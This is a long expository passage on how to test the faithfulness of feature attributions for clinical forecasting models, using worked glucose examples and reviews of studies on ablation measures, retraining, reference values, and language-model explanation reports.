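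Even a genuine pass is weak evidence that the numbers in an explanation are correct. An input can only push the forecast up or down, so an attribution method that assigned signs at random would be right half the time. Two of the formulas that fit the invented patient's records pass every direction test, but one attributes twice as large a fall to insulin as the other. Only a check on size could distinguish them, and that would require knowing how strongly this patient responds to insulin.

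Checks on the size of an effect carry a different risk, because physiological knowledge is incomplete and people vary. Shakeri notes that insulin sensitivity can differ tenfold between individuals. Interventional Flow Matching uses the same limits for everyone, so it could penalise a correct response in an unusually sensitive or resistant patient. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

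The simulators are also incomplete. Zou and colleagues point out that the UVA/Padova simulator leaves out some of the processes that affect glucose during exercise, and that stress, sleep and hormone cycles can change a person's response over time. A model trained on real patients might learn one of these effects and then score badly because the simulator leaves it out.

Prendin and colleagues describe how a real pattern could look like an error. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin and lowers glucose. If a patient often exercises around mealtimes but the records don't include the exercise, a model may learn that glucose rises little or even falls after carbohydrate. The attribution to carbohydrate would look wrong, and reading it as the effect of food would be a mistake, but it might reflect the patient's actual habits.

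A researcher's expectation is unlikely to be wrong about the direction of insulin's effect. When SSMCGM-Stream predicted that small doses of insulin would raise glucose, confounding was a far better explanation than a discovery about insulin. The expectation is more likely to be wrong about timing, interactions between inputs and less well understood influences such as stress. For many other inputs, such as a patient's income, physiology provides no expected direction to check the glucose forecast against.

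## Ablation agreement and how it is measured

A researcher can test an explanation that attributes a forecast to income by replacing the patient's income with a reference value and running the model again. If the forecast doesn't change, the explanation is hard to defend. This kind of test needs no medical expertise and works for any input, which is partly why most automatic tests of faithfulness use some form of it.

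Ablation tests are good at identifying explanation methods that do no better than chance. They are less reliable for choosing the best of several decent methods, because the top-ranked method can depend on how a researcher adds up the changes in the forecast.

### Measures designed for probabilities

Most of these measures come from research on text and images, where a model gives a probability for each possible label. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of models that read text, defines two of them. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the predicted label and $R$ for the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the patient's inputs with $R$ removed, and $x_R$ the inputs with everything except $R$ removed. Then

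$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has an 80% chance of dying, and the explanation lists lactate and blood pressure as the important inputs. If removing those two lowers the probability to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If keeping only those two gives 70%, sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Both scores depend on how many inputs $R$ contains, so the benchmark also repeats the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

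Deletion and insertion curves use the whole ranking of inputs. *RISE* (2018) introduced them for image classifiers. In the deletion test, a researcher removes inputs one at a time, from the highest ranked to the lowest, and plots the model's predicted probability after each removal. A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with every input removed and restores them in the same order. A good ranking then makes the probability rise early, so the area is large.

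The last common measure removes one input at a time and puts it back before removing the next. The researcher ranks the inputs by how far each removal moved the forecast, ranks them again by the size of their attributions, and compares the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Removing inputs one at a time takes one extra forecast per input, which is slow for a long document but trivial for a hospital model with 131 inputs. This method misses inputs that can stand in for each other. If a model uses the higher of two equal blood pressure readings, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both might change the forecast a lot.

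### Adapting them to a glucose forecast

A glucose forecast has no predicted label and no confidence to lose, so these measures need some changes. Take model A from the invented patient's records, which adds 3 mg/dL per gram of carbohydrate and subtracts 20 per unit of insulin. For the meal with 60 g and 6 units more than average, removing an input means resetting it to the average meal:

| Inputs kept | Forecast change in glucose (mg/dL) |
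|---|---|
| Carbs and insulin | +60 |
| Insulin only | −120 |
| Carbs only | +180 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing carbohydrate moves the forecast by 180 and removing insulin moves it by 120, which matches the size of the attributions, +180 and −120. But the original formula gives insulin a comprehensiveness of 60 − 180, or −120. For a text classifier, a negative value suggests that the removed words were not the reason for the prediction. Here it only means that insulin lowers glucose. The simplest remedy is to use the absolute value of the change.

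Another remedy is to test the two directions separately. Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, do this for forecasts of household electricity use. They remove the input that supposedly raised each forecast most and check that the forecast falls, then separately remove the one that supposedly lowered it most and check that it rises. They report the average change as a percentage of the original forecast. A percentage would suit forecasts of glucose level, which is never close to zero, but not forecasts of the change in glucose. If the forecast is a rise of 1 mg/dL, a shift of 10 mg/dL counts as 1,000%.

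*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adapts the curves by measuring the area between the curve and a straight line from the full forecast to the forecast with every input removed. This replaces the area down to zero, since zero has no special meaning for most numerical forecasts. In model A, the line runs from 60 to 0. Removing carbohydrate first takes the forecast from 60 to −120 and then to 0, and the area between the line and the curve is 75, counting the whole sequence of removals as a length of 1. Removing insulin first takes the forecast from 60 to 180 and then to 0, which gives −75.

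That paper compared six explanation methods on two datasets. A version of SHAP did best overall, and integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster. The paper also proves that, under a certain condition, ordering inputs by their Shapley values gives the best possible area. SHAP estimates those values, so its win is partly due to the choice of test.

### Why the comparison is a random ranking

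These scores mean little on their own, because removing almost any part of a patient's record will change the forecast somewhat. Suppose an explanation of model A wrongly ranks insulin above carbohydrate. Removing its top input still moves the forecast by 120 mg/dL, which sounds impressive until one works out what a coin toss would achieve:

| Measure (mg/dL) | Carbs ranked first (correct) | Insulin ranked first (wrong) | Average of random rankings |
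|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the top input is removed (higher is better) | 180 | 120 | 150 |
| Change when only the top input is kept (lower is better) | 120 | 180 | 150 |
| Area between line and deletion curve (higher is better) | 75 | −75 | 0 |

The wrong ranking does worse than chance on all three. Correlations also need to be compared with chance when there are few inputs. With four inputs, two rankings that differ only by swapping one pair of adjacent inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and a random ranking reaches 0.8 or more one time in six.

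Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, scores attributions against a random ranking. He masked parts of the sales history of 30 grocery products, both in order of attribution and in random order, and measured the gap between the two curves. The average gap was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, both statistically significant. But the gaps varied between products, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44 respectively, so for some products the attributions were probably no better than a random order. Attributions from a medical model could easily be no better than random for some patients too.

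### Inputs that cancel each other out

In model A, removing both inputs moves the forecast by only 60, less than removing either one alone, because their effects have opposite signs. An explanation that correctly names both inputs as important therefore looks worse than one that names carbohydrate alone.

Cancellation can even give a bad ranking a higher score than a correct one. Suppose the model had two minor inputs that raised this forecast by 40 and 35. Removing both would change the forecast by 75, while removing carbohydrate and insulin, the two most important inputs, would change it by only 60 because their effects partly cancel.

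In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) showed that changing only the order in which values are removed can change how well an explanation scores. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 32 measurements over 48 hours, using 22,988 intensive care admissions in the public MIMIC-III database. They then removed the 10% of values that each explanation ranked highest and counted how many patients kept the same predicted outcome. A lower percentage is better. When they ranked values by the size of their integrated gradients attribution, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same attributions by signed value, so that the removed values all pushed in the same direction, 85.5% did. That was better than the 93.0% for Extrmask, a newer method that learns which values to mask.

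Their solution is to remove values one at a time and add up the size of every step, so that a fall can't cancel an earlier rise. They call the total the cumulative prediction difference:

$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_k)-F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\bigr\rVert_1$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the input after removing the $k$ values with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, and $F$ gives the probability of each outcome. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, or the absolute change in the forecast if it is a single number. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the values with the smallest attributions first and should be low.

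For model A, removing carbohydrate and then insulin gives steps of 180 and 120, which total 300, so both inputs now count in full. But removing insulin first gives steps of 120 and 180, which also total 300. In any model that adds up its inputs' effects, the total over all inputs is the same for every order, so a researcher can use the measure to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one only by stopping before every input is removed. After one removal, the score is 180 if carbohydrate is removed first and 120 if insulin is.

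The new measure reverses some of the results, so the choice of measure can change which method a developer picks. With 20% of the values removed at once, Extrmask scored 0.234 for comprehensiveness and integrated gradients scored 0.001, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 50 values removed cumulatively, integrated gradients scored 0.342 and Extrmask scored 0.204.

Jang and colleagues point out that a method can inflate its score on the cumulative measure by alternating between inputs that raise the forecast and inputs that lower it. Suppose four inputs are equally important. Two raise the log-odds of death (the scale on which many risk models add up their inputs) by 2, and two lower it by 2, so the risk is 50%. Removing the two that raise the risk first takes it from 50% to 12% and then only to 2%, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it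 is near zero. The sizes of the changes over all four removals add up to 0.96. Alternating keeps the risk moving between 50% and 12%, and the total is 1.52. Jang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to ignore whether an input raises or lowers the forecast when ordering the inputs.

Jang and colleagues also introduced an explanation method called TIMING, which adapts integrated gradients to time series by holding random stretches of the record at their real values. It scored 0.366 against 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients, a difference about as large as the standard error of either figure. On one artificial dataset where the experimenter had planted the important inputs, TIMING had the highest cumulative score but found far fewer of those inputs than another method, ContraLSP. They reply that a model may not use the planted inputs. That is possible, but then the artificial data can't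 confirm that the cumulative measure ranks the best method highest.

### Explaining a change in risk

Hospital monitoring systems update their forecasts as new measurements arrive, and doctors often care more about the change than the level. A 40% risk of sepsis is good news if the last forecast was 70% and alarming if it was 10%. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, explain the difference that the newest measurements make:

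$$\Delta=f(\text{record with newest measurements})-f(\text{record without them})$$

DeltaSHAP divides $\Delta$ among the newest measurements using Shapley values. To leave a measurement out, it carries forward the patient's previous value. For example, if a patient's oxygen saturation has just dropped from 92% to 60%, the new reading's attribution depends on what the forecast would have been if saturation had stayed at 92%.

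To test this, Kim and colleagues average the cumulative prediction difference over every stopping point up to $K$ removals:

$$\mathrm{AUPD}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CPD}(k)$$

The average gives early removals more weight, which fixes the problem with model A. Removing carbohydrate first gives (180 + 300)/2 = 240, and removing insulin first gives (120 + 300)/2 = 210. The same averaging applies to the removal of the least important inputs, where a low score is better, and to the change in the model's AUROC as inputs are removed.

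DeltaSHAP was tested against eight other methods on two tasks, predicting deterioration within 24 hours in MIMIC-III and sepsis within 12 hours in another public dataset. On the first task, its AUPD was 22.6, compared with 14.0 for the next best method. These figures are multiplied by 10,000, so the actual values are about 0.23 and 0.14 percentage points of risk.

The DeltaSHAP paper suggests that the method's lead partly reflects the ability of Shapley values to capture how inputs interact. Its results point mostly to the use of previous values to fill gaps. DeltaSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging over 25 random orders of the inputs, which gave a score of 22.58, but a single order still gave 22.14. Filling gaps with zeros instead of previous values cut the score to 8.49, lower than the scores of six of the eight rivals. The test also replaces removed measurements with previous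 values, which gives DeltaSHAP a large advantage over any method that uses a different reference value.

Three other methods scored slightly better than DeltaSHAP on the deterioration task when measured by how much the AUROC changed after their top-ranked inputs were removed. This change is a doubtful guide to faithfulness because it depends on which patients really deteriorated. Removing an input that the model uses wrongly could improve the AUROC, and the formula ignores the direction of the change, so the improvement would count the same as a loss.

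The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have been useful for interpreting the deterioration task. For all eight rivals on that task, removing the top-ranked inputs moved the forecast less than removing the bottom-ranked ones, the opposite of what we would hope for. This doesn't prove that the rivals were worse than chance, because the two tests don't remove exactly the same number of inputs.

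### Six methods on nine hospital models

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, did include a random ranking. They used diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same intensive care and hospital database, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. For each of these three tasks they trained three neural networks, giving nine pairings of model and task. The networks were StageNet, which processes the record step by step; a transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

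They applied six explanation methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases. Besides integrated gradients and SHAP, they tested the following:

- LIME, which alters the inputs many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting forecasts.
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network's layers.
- GIM, which adjusts gradients for the way parts of an attention model compensate for each other.
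- Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies the attention weights by how strongly the forecast responds to them. It works only on models with attention, so it has six pairings.

Fan and colleagues counted how often each method outscored the others:

| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
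| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three of nine pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, a method no better than random would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, so it is hard to recommend either method for these models. LIME was run with only 200 altered inputs per case, however, and might improve with more. DeepLIFT's three losses were all on models with attention, so it may still be reasonable for other models.

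The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is better than integrated gradients is much weaker. It won four of six comparisons, but it would win at least four about a third of the time if the two methods were equally likely to win each one. A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. Speed is a stronger reason to prefer gradient-weighted attention, which ran about 15 times faster. Explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

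Fan and colleagues suggest that gradient-weighted attention did poorly on the transformer that predicts length of stay because that model was badly trained. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with about 58% for the other two models. Poor training does little to excuse the result, since a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

To produce the ranking, they combined the two ablation measures into one score:

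$$\text{score}=\text{comprehensiveness}\times(1-\text{sufficiency})$$

The formula often gives comprehensiveness much more weight than sufficiency. Suppose removing one method's chosen inputs lowers the probability by 0.10, and keeping only those inputs lowers it by 0.40. Its score is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. For a second method, removing the chosen inputs lowers the probability by 0.05, and keeping only those inputs leaves it unchanged. Its score is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The first method scores higher even though its chosen inputs don't reproduce the forecast on their own.

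The score is also misleading when comprehensiveness is negative, which can happen when the removed inputs had been lowering the probability. At a comprehensiveness of −0.10, worsening the sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the score from −0.09 to −0.05. The formula also doesn't work for a glucose forecast, because subtracting mg/dL from 1 is meaningless. Both changes would first have to be converted to fractions, and model A's total change of 60 is too small to serve as the denominator because either input alone has a larger effect. Reporting the two measures separately would avoid these problems.

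Both also remove many inputs at once, so cancellation could have affected the ranking. Integrated gradients did well in this study but very badly on the same kind of measure in the study by Jang and colleagues, where its comprehensiveness was close to zero. The two studies used different data and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to be careful about naming a best method.

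*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) also reports a ranking that changed with the model. Its new method had a higher AOPC than integrated gradients on four of five clinical models (0.086 against 0.060 on one of them), but a lower AOPC on the fifth (0.016 against 0.067). A hospital would do better to run the test on its own model than to rely on a published ranking.

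### Testing explanations written in words

Some systems pass the attributions to a language model, which writes a short report for the doctor. Ablation can test such a report if it contains a claim about the forecasting model that someone can try out. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, used ablation to test a particularly useful kind of claim, about whether a missing medical test is worth ordering.

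The forecasting model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. It uses age, sex, education, memory and thinking tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, spinal fluid and a gene. In practice, the two scans, the spinal fluid and the gene data are often missing. Kamalov took 307 people who had all four, hid every combination of them, and had language models explain the resulting forecasts for 40 of these people. Because he still had the hidden data, he could restore it and see the effect.

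Write $x_M$ for a record in which the set of tests $M$ is missing, and $x_{M\setminus\{k\}}$ for the same record with test $k$ restored. A claim that test $k$ would change the assessment is correct if

$$\bigl|f(x_{M\setminus\{k\}})-f(x_M)\bigr|\ge 0.10$$

Ablation agreement compares what a report says about the forecasting model with what that model does. For example, if a report says that a PET scan would make no difference, but restoring the scan raises the model's predicted risk from 35% to 52%, the report is wrong about the model. SSMCGM-Stream's test of its language model only checked whether the text repeated the forecast correctly.

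Kamalov tested three open models from the Qwen2.5 family and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger commercial model, with four kinds of instructions. These are the percentages of correct claims about missing tests:

| Instructions | Three open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the attributions | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Same, with missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fill in a template | 40.5% | 81.5% |
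| Template, with failed claims sent back for revision | 69.4% | 99.9% |

The first two rows are based on only a few hundred claims each, because the models seldom mentioned the value of a missing test unless the template required it. The poor results are not surprising, since the language models saw the attributions but had no information about what the forecast would be with another test, and so had to guess.

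These percentages need a simple baseline, just as rankings need a random one, because restoring a test usually made little difference. Across all four kinds of instructions, always answering "this test would not change the assessment" would have been right for about 74% of the open models' claims and 83% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Compared with that baseline, only the last figure in the table, 99.9%, is clearly impressive.

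That figure also depends on the restored test's result, which the checking program needed in order to send failed claims back. A real patient who has never had a PET scan has no such result. Kamalov suggests rerunning the forecasting model with hypothetical results, which seems sensible, but the report could then describe only how a positive or negative scan would change the forecast.

The attributions had a related fault before they were given to any language model. When a test is missing, the forecasting model uses a substitute, such as an average value or a marker for "missing", and the attribution method gives credit to this substitute. Across five ways of handling missing data, tests that nobody had carried out received 12% to 23% of the total attribution. When all four tests were missing, they received 28% to 45%. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. Some of it may be legitimate,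 because it can be informative that a doctor didn't order a test, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence from a scan that never happened.

Language models sometimes made the same mistake in what they wrote. With the basic instructions, about 2% of the open models' claims that named a type of data cited a missing test as evidence. Naming the missing tests in the instructions cut this to 0.1%. Kamalov reports that each "unit" of phantom attribution doubled the odds of this error. A unit is the change from 0% to 100% of the attribution, so an increase of 10 percentage points would raise the odds by only about 7%.

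Claims about direction were harder to check. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 reports from the open models contained at least one statement that contradicted the attributions or misstated a fact about the patient. The automatic checker flagged none of them. It searched for explicit sentences such as "low memory scores raised the risk", but the reports often conveyed direction through a heading or a list. Sending failed claims back did not make these statements more accurate, because the checker did not detect most of them.

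## When ablation gives the wrong answer

Suppose an explanation of a glucose forecast ranks insulin first, and removing insulin from the record moves the forecast more than removing anything else. It is natural to conclude that the explanation is faithful, but this conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The forecast moves because the model has lost information, and not because the altered record is unlike its training data.
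2. The reference value really represents the absence of the input.
3. Removing an input that the model uses will change the forecast.
4. The explanation method could have failed the test.

Each premise fails in some medical cases. Repairs exist, but a repair for one problem often makes another worse.

### Records unlike anything in the training data

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an off-distribution input can distort an ablation test. An image classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of a large set of photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the useful information, so most of the original fall came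 from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

The invented patient's three models have the same problem in miniature. All of them fit one formula:

$$\text{forecast}=\text{carbs}+k\,(\text{carbs}-10\times\text{insulin})$$

Model A has $k=2$, model B has $k=-1$ and model C has $k=0$. The bracketed term is zero for every meal the patient has eaten, so past records contain no information about $k$. Resetting insulin to its average for the 60 g meal changes the forecast by $60k$, which is +120 for model A, −60 for model B and 0 for model C. The ablation result therefore depends entirely on $k$, which the data left undetermined.

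A model's output for a strange record is still its output, so in that sense ablation can't be wrong about the model. For a patient about to change a dose, $k$ is the number that matters, but a neural network has no single $k$. Its response to a large meal without insulin may be an accident of training, and quite different from its response to a slightly smaller meal. If a mortality model will only ever receive ordinary records, its behaviour on impossible ones is weak evidence about why it gave an ordinary patient a 40% risk.

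### When zero or "missing" is a symptom

A patient forgets to take insulin with lunch, and the model correctly forecasts high glucose because the recorded dose is zero. If ablation replaces the insulin input with a reference value of zero, the forecast does not change, and insulin appears to have played no part in it. Replacing the zero with the patient's usual dose would lower the forecast and show that it depended on the missed dose.

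*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in medical images of pressure recorded along the oesophagus. Some patients lack the normal pressure waves that push food down, so low values are the sign of disease. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives these values almost no attribution, although they should get the most. Geiger and colleagues argue that the reference should be a medically plausible image that closely resembles the patient's but shows no disease.

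Marking a value as missing doesn't solve the problem. *GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for intensive care that receives each measurement along with a second input recording whether anyone took it. Deleting a lactate result from the record replaces it with the information that nobody measured lactate. That could lower the predicted risk if doctors mostly order the test for patients who worry them.

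### Inputs that duplicate each other

A test that removes one input at a time can contradict sound attributions when inputs are duplicates. Suppose a patient wears two glucose sensors, both showing 180 mg/dL, and the model uses the higher reading. With a reference value of 120 mg/dL, the Shapley value correctly gives each sensor +30, but the test gives both zero because removing either one still leaves a reading of 180.

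Sensor traces contain many near-duplicate readings (glucose, for example, changes little in five minutes), so removing one reading may have little effect even if the model uses it. Related inputs can be removed together, but someone has to choose the groups. The 131 inputs of the Britsch mortality model form 8,515 pairs and 366,145 groups of three. Medical knowledge can narrow the choice, for example by pairing blood pressure with norepinephrine, but the test then depends on medical judgement.

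### Methods that win by construction

The simplest explanation method, occlusion, removes each input in turn and reports the change in the forecast as that input's attribution. If researchers then judge occlusion by the same procedure, with the same reference value, it scores a perfect correlation on every model. Sarpong and Commey describe a related case, in which researchers score explanations by whether the attributions add up to the change in the forecast. Any method with the completeness property passes this test automatically.

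Other overlaps are harder to spot. DeltaSHAP filled gaps with the patient's previous values, as did the test in which it scored best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further. It searches directly for the ranking with the best insertion and deletion curves, then uses the same curves to compare that ranking with other methods. *DeepFaith* (2025) presents a system that learns to explain from a combination of faithfulness measures, and evaluates it on ten of them.

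Optimising a good measure is reasonable, but scoring best on it afterwards shows that the optimisation worked and is no evidence that the measure captures faithfulness. A test with a different replacement value would be more informative, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* repeats its comparison with a second value.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of off-distribution inputs. They removed the pixels that an explanation ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, and because the new network was trained on altered images, the fall should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. By this test, integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than a random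 ranking.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, which required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. A hospital model that trains in minutes would take much less computation to test.

A more serious problem is that the explanation describes the original model, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a fall in accuracy after retraining still suggests that the removed inputs mattered to the original. To support retraining, they used artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs carried the signal, while a shared disturbance affected all 16. The original model's accuracy fell quickly when they removed the other 12 inputs, but a retrained model did just as well without them.

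The formula for their data suggests that the damage was real, although they treat it as a false alarm. The 12 inputs are suppressors, like age in the blood pressure example, and the original model used them to cancel the disturbance. The retrained model could cancel it with the four inputs that were left. So the test without retraining gave the correct result for the original model, while ROAR correctly measured how much information the remaining data contained.

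ROAR would give a badly wrong answer for the invented patient. Model C uses only carbohydrate. If someone removes carbohydrate and retrains, the new model can learn 10 × insulin, which is model B, and forecast every past meal perfectly. ROAR would then rate carbohydrate as unimportant to model C.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of ROAR to intensive care. They kept the half of each patient's readings that the model's attributions ranked highest, the half they ranked lowest, or a random half, and retrained each time. These are the AUROCs for predicting death in hospital:

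| Readings kept | GARLIC | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.864 | 0.831 |
| Highest-ranked half | 0.856 | 0.770 |
| Random half | 0.747 | 0.729 |
| Lowest-ranked half | 0.711 | 0.762 |

GARLIC's results were in the expected order, and its top half was almost as good as the full record. The half that RETAIN ranked least important was better than a random half and nearly as good as its top half. The lowest-ranked half was better than the random half in five of six comparisons involving RETAIN and two other older models. A statistical test for the expected order was still significant for all of them, so a significant result doesn't guarantee that order.

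The random halves gave quite variable results, which may explain some of the reversals. Another possibility is that the pattern of gaps contained information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this in small photographs. A network trained only on the outlines of the removed regions identified the object almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given whole images. An attribution method selects different readings for patients who look likely to die, so the gaps it leaves could similarly help a retrained model predict death.

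### Realistic replacement values

Rong and colleagues proposed a fix, called ROAD, that makes the gaps hard to detect by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They checked it by ranking eight explanation methods twice, removing the most important pixels first in one ranking and the least important first in the other. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed replacement colour and about 0.6 with ROAD's values. With ROAD's values, retraining made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it and cut the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

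Realistic values have a cost when inputs are correlated. For the invented patient, the realistic replacement for insulin at a 60 g meal is 6 extra units, which is what the patient actually took. The forecast doesn't move in any of the three models:

| How insulin is removed from the large meal | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the average dose | +120 | −60 | 0 |
| Replace with the dose that usually goes with the meal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
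| Retrain a model without insulin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both repairs avoid using the meal that never happened, but neither shows the difference between the models. I see no way around this trade-off when two inputs always change together, because separating their effects requires a combination that the records don't contain.

Neither repair prevents a method from scoring well for irrelevant reasons. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. With a blurred map, the tests remove solid blocks of an image, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On one dataset, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle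 of the same area was removed. Tests on glucose traces probably have the same bias, since twelve scattered readings are much easier to reconstruct from their neighbours than one missing hour.

### A map with no false attributions

Geiger and colleagues evaluated ablation tests using oesophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which experts had outlined the disease. They took an integrated gradients map and deleted every attribution outside the outline, so the resulting map contained no false attributions by the experts' standard.

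Geiger and colleagues then replaced pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. If the tests measured medical correctness, the cleaned map should have produced one of the fastest falls, but it did not do this consistently on any of the three datasets. The results also depended on whether the replacement value was the image's average, the midpoint of its range or the average of healthy images. They concluded that ablation was not a meaningful measure of attribution quality in their setting.

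They give two possible reasons and say their experiment can't distinguish between them. The altered images may have been off-distribution, or the classifier may have used information outside the outlines. In the second case, the ablation tests were right, because the cleaned map was plausible but not faithful. The study is therefore good evidence that ablation and expert outlines can disagree, but weaker evidence that ablation is at fault.

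The study's preferred reference was an artificially generated healthy version of the patient's image. It reduced the share of attribution outside the outlines from 85% to 72% for the pressure recordings, from 92% to 85% for the X-rays and from 65% to 60% for the brain scans. Some of this improvement is automatic, since integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel identical in the two images. Most of the attribution still fell outside the outlines, which makes it harder to rule out that the classifiers were using something there.

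### Replacing the ventricle

Ablating a control region can separate the effect of losing information from the effect of altering the image. Han and Kim (2026) used this method in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* to test two neural networks that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, because a black patch could itself act as a signal. Then they did the same to a control region of equal area outside the ventricle and compared the resulting changes in the estimate.

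| | R(2+1)D network | VideoMAE network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between attributions and ventricle, relative to chance | 4.20 | 3.55 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control area | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 13% | 62% |
| How well overlap picks out cases that depend on the ventricle (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

R(2+1)D depended on the ventricle far more than VideoMAE did, although the two networks had similar overlap. In most of VideoMAE's cases, replacing the ventricle barely changed the forecast, and high overlap was almost useless for identifying the cases in which it used the ventricle. The same test of R(2+1)D on children gave similar results, with a ratio of 3.4 and an AUROC of 0.70.

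This is a serious problem for scoring heat maps against anatomy. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for tumour images, where better overlap with a lesion shows that the map points to the lesion, but not that the classifier relies more on the lesion.

The result also depended on which frames were ablated. Experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames of each video, so the natural choice was to replace it only in those two. When Han and Kim did this, the ventricle had 0.95 times the effect of the control area, and 95% of cases showed no dependence on either region, because the network could still estimate the ejection fraction from the other 30 frames. From this test alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the network ignored the ventricle.

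Repeating the full replacement with new random pixels gave very consistent results, with a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98. That rules out noise as an explanation, but results can be consistent even when too few frames are replaced.

The control region may not be a perfect match for the ventricle. A ventricle full of blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the replacement pixels come from outside it, so filling it with them probably changes the picture more than replacing tissue with other tissue. This could inflate both ratios, though it is less likely to explain why one is three times the other. Han and Kim also point out that a network could infer the same information from the surrounding heart muscle, in which case the test would wrongly indicate that the network doesn't use the ventricle.

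They argue that deletion and insertion curves can't replace their test, because the curves use the attribution's own ranking and so assume the ranking is meaningful. I think this goes too far, since a meaningless ranking would do no better than a random one. But choosing a region from anatomy does have an advantage, because we can then see what the model depends on before computing an attribution.

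### Artificial data with a planted signal

When researchers build data in which they decide which inputs matter, they can compare ablation scores with a known answer. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made eight sets of artificial 150-step time series. Each series contained random noise and one pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length, and the task was to tell a small pattern (class 0) from a large one (class 1).

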